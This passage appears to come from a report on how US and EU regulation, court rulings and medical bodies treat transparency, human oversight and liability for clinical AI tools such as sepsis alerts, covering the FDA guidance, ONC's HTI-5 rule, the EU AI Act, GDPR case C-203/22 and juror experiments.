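| Clause | What the developer should provide | Kind of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The software's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients | Provenance |
| (b) | The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be | Provenance |
| (c) | A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | Provenance |
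| (d) | Relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Case reasons |

The account of the method in clause (c) can be a summary with a level of detail that suits the user. The developer of a boosted-tree model could probably explain that the score comes from several hundred decision trees and describe how it trained them, without printing the trees. The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the people in it resemble their own patients. The study results should show any groups in which the model is untested or its performance varies widely.

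The FDA wants this information "regardless of the complexity of the software", and developers can't leave it out on the grounds that the software is proprietary. A complex model can pass if its developer describes it properly. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and recommends showing the facts that matter most to the decision first, with further detail available, much like the layers that Gigiu proposed for the NHS.

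Disclosing a program's provenance is not enough to keep the FDA from classifying it as a device. In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record and the report of her latest mammogram, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses its purpose, its intended users and patients, and a summary of its performance. The FDA would still classify it as a device because the doctor can't tell what information the program took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A strict reliabilist would object only to the missing details about testing.

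In one FDA example that passes, software uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up for a patient with chronic lung disease. It shows the patient's averages beside those of similar patients and flags problems such as days with no step count. This is close to what the intermediate view recommends. The guidance does less to ensure faithfulness. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to run usability tests. These can show that doctors understand a list of key variables, but not that the list describes what the model did.

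### When there is no time to review

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much its developer discloses. The FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

In several of the FDA's examples, how the agency treats software depends on how soon someone must act. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. It does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and prompts an immediate response. Its list of devices also includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Adding reasons to the ward doctor's alert might help the doctor, but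 it would not make the alert exempt.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it is subject to the FDA's rules for devices, and the developer may need clearance or approval first. Most AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised analyse images, so they could not have qualified for the exemption.

Under American law, the developer of an opaque model must therefore either give clinicians enough information to check its advice or submit the product to the FDA for review. FDA review makes sense for emergencies, when doctors have no time to study a model's documentation. Oddly, though, the developer of software that lists suitable allergy drugs must let doctors review the basis of the list to stay exempt from FDA regulation, while the developer of a sepsis alarm doesn't have to meet that criterion. FDA authorisation is also little evidence that a device benefits patients, since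 Lunde found outcome studies for hardly any authorised devices.

The exemption can also cover advice that is hard to check against later outcomes. Another of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient using a database of clinical study results. It provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. A doctor with time to read the studies could judge that advice well. A neural network trained on doctors' past choices, like the digital tumour board that Bleher and Braun discuss, would have no such studies to provide.

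This scheme is hard to apply to language models. The FDA intends to regulate software that makes a specific diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that links each statement to a guideline would probably be in a better position than one that answers from its training alone, although the link wouldn't prove that the guideline had determined the answer.

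### A disclosure duty that ends in December 2026

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also known as ASTP, runs a certification programme for record systems. Nearly all American hospitals (over 96%) and 78% of doctors in office practice use software certified under it, according to government figures cited in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

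The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December that year, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a developer whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule was mainly about provenance and did not require an explanation of each patient's score.

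ONC has now decided to abolish these requirements. In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for AI "model cards", ONC's term for the disclosures. The final rule, HTI-5, removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still removes the AI disclosure requirements. Developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

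ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for a few amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule. Developers therefore still have these duties in early December 2026, but only for a few more weeks.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the burden on developers discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers of the cards were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software.

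That objection is strong. If doctors on a night shift don't open a model card, the screen they see may need to change, but the hospital's committee still needs the information in it. Theunissen and Browning's institutional explanation depends on developers telling hospitals how they built and tested a model. A hospital can still demand this in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may struggle to get the terms a large one can.

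ONC's point about the FDA is only partly right. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum standard left for them. That slightly understates what remains, because a developer that wants its software exempt from that review must still let clinicians review the basis of the software's advice. The FDA's recommendations for how to do this overlap heavily with the old source attributes. But developers don't have to submit exempt software to the FDA, so a hospital may be the first to notice that a description is missing or wrong.

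Since May 2025, the nondiscrimination rule has required hospitals and clinicians who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the disclosure requirements as a way to help clinicians comply with this rule. The duty will still apply to hospitals from 28 December, when they lose guaranteed access to information that helps them meet it.

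Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which outputs their staff override, and gives an example from insurance. A Medicare pilot uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The public learned this only because the government had kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

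### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union takes a more direct approach in its AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI. High-risk AI includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a typical sepsis alert would count as high-risk.

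| Article | Duty | Who has it | Kind of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Developer | Partial support for replay |
| 13 | Supply instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and data, and on interpreting its output | Developer | Provenance, and case reasons where the system can give them |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Developer | Enough understanding to interpret and override an output |
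| 26 | Assign competent, trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months | Hospital | Partial support for replay |

Article 13 requires high-risk AI to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret an output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, any known circumstances in which it could endanger health and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A developer could argue that this phrase allows an opaque model with no explanation method. However, the developer would still have to show that the hospital can interpret the output, which would be difficult if doctors received only a number.

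Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes something close to clinical authority. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The article does not require them to follow the model's calculations. The developer must make this oversight possible as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

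The article also requires developers to help people stay aware of automation bias. The trial of trained physicians that Ashoo describes suggests that awareness may not be enough. A hospital could comply with the article's wording by giving doctors a warning and an override button, but to fulfil its purpose the hospital would have to check whether doctors override the right outputs.

The original Act would have imposed these duties on medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law in 2026, the Omnibus, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The duties may never apply directly, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that would move medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties have no direct effect. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. If the European Parliament and the member states'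 governments accept this change, what doctors learn about a model will depend on how much of Articles 13 and 14 the Commission carries over.

Existing EU device law applies in the meantime. Since May 2021 it has required manufacturers of new devices to evaluate them clinically, supply instructions, monitor them after sale, and design any software to perform repeatably and reliably. These duties produce a good deal of documentation about how a device was developed and tested, but device law has no equivalent of the detailed list in Article 14 of the AI Act of what a human overseer must be able to do.

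### What patients can ask to have explained

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on high-risk AI and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the original timetable, this right was to take effect on 2 August 2026.

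The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses of AI listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, while most medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. A ward patient therefore couldn't use it to ask about her sepsis score. Annex III does include software that triages emergency patients or decides who is eligible for public health care, so a patient put at the back of the queue by triage software might have a claim against the hospital. Even then, the hospital would have to give reasons for the decision in that patient's case but wouldn't have to set out the calculation.

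Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a related right to ask for meaningful information about "the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The case arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that she could not afford it.

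The Court held that the credit-scoring company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. It also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

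The company could not refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets. If it believed an explanation would reveal them, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

The ruling has less force on a hospital ward, because a decision is not purely automated when a doctor examines the patient before making it. But in an earlier credit case from 2023, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision because a lender drew strongly on it. A hospital protocol that started antibiotics after every alert might therefore give patients a right to an explanation. So might a ward where doctors nearly always followed the software's recommendations, although the Court has yet to decide such a case.

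### What professional bodies expect

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. It holds doctors responsible for how they use AI even if they can't explain how the system works. Doctors should be able to give a clinical reason for following or departing from an AI system's advice, so "the software recommended it" would not be adequate. The guidance has no legal force until a board acts on it.

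The Federation therefore expects doctors to give reasons but doesn't require developers to supply any. This is fair if the doctor has independent reasons, such as a high lactate level. Holm's argument implies that it is much less fair if the doctor has only an opaque recommendation. A cautious doctor might respond by refusing to act on any output they can't confirm, which is roughly Chan's rule for using AI as a co-pilot.

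The American Medical Association puts more of the burden on developers. In June 2025 it adopted a policy calling for clinical AI tools to come with safety and efficacy data and with explanations of their outputs that doctors can access, interpret and act on. The AMA wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, rather than the developer to judge whether a tool is explainable. It also holds that a developer's intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

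This amounts to demanding provenance and case reasons. Independent judgement is a sensible addition, because a developer can easily produce a list of influential facts that looks plausible but doesn't reflect how the algorithm reached its output. The policy commits the AMA to campaign for these measures but doesn't bind developers.

In October 2025, the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI that calls for a physician to stay "in the loop", able to review and overrule the software and responsible for the patient's care. Like the AMA's policy, the statement depends on governments and national associations to put it into effect. Neither position would require a doctor to inspect every step of a model.

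### Liability for following or overruling an algorithm

If a patient sues, an American court generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances. The answer does not depend only on whether the doctor followed an algorithm's advice or whether that advice was good. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly have to reason from these general principles.

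Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law encourages doctors to stick to standard care. Suppose an algorithm recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, and that dose would be best for the patient. A doctor who gives the normal dose is probably safe from liability even if the patient does badly, but one who gives the high dose risks liability if it causes harm. It is therefore safest for doctors to use the software to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a model that can detect what doctors miss.

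*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. The study gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors. Price and colleagues' analysis may therefore underestimate how willing jurors are to excuse a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation.

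A later experiment is closer to the ward doctor's problem. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed than if no AI had been used. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

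That last finding gives doctors a practical reason to want a model's provenance. Most sepsis alerts are false alarms, so dismissing one can be reasonable, but jurors may disagree if they know only that the computer gave a warning and the patient then collapsed. The doctor has a better defence if the hospital can show that 70 of every 100 such alerts are false. A note written at the time would strengthen that defence further, such as "examined, no sign of infection, antibiotics were preventive, lactate normal, will review in two hours". Case reasons would make it easier to write a note that addresses the alert itself.

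Both experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue before reaching a verdict, any of which could change the results. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation of the AI's output would help a doctor who overruled the AI. An explanation could hurt the doctor's case, because dismissing the warning would be harder to defend if the screen had correctly listed falling platelets.

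If doctors believe that juries will punish them for overruling an alert, some will treat patients who don't need treatment. A doctor who gives unnecessary antibiotics is unlikely to face a lawsuit unless the patient has a serious reaction, whereas missed sepsis can kill. Chan's worry that doctors may follow software to protect themselves therefore seems realistic, even though no law requires them to do so.

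Hospitals and developers can be liable too. A hospital may have been negligent in choosing, installing or monitoring the software. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

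The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the developer rebuts the presumption. A developer that can't explain its model may therefore find it harder to defend against a claim. The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence, which remains a matter for national law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI.
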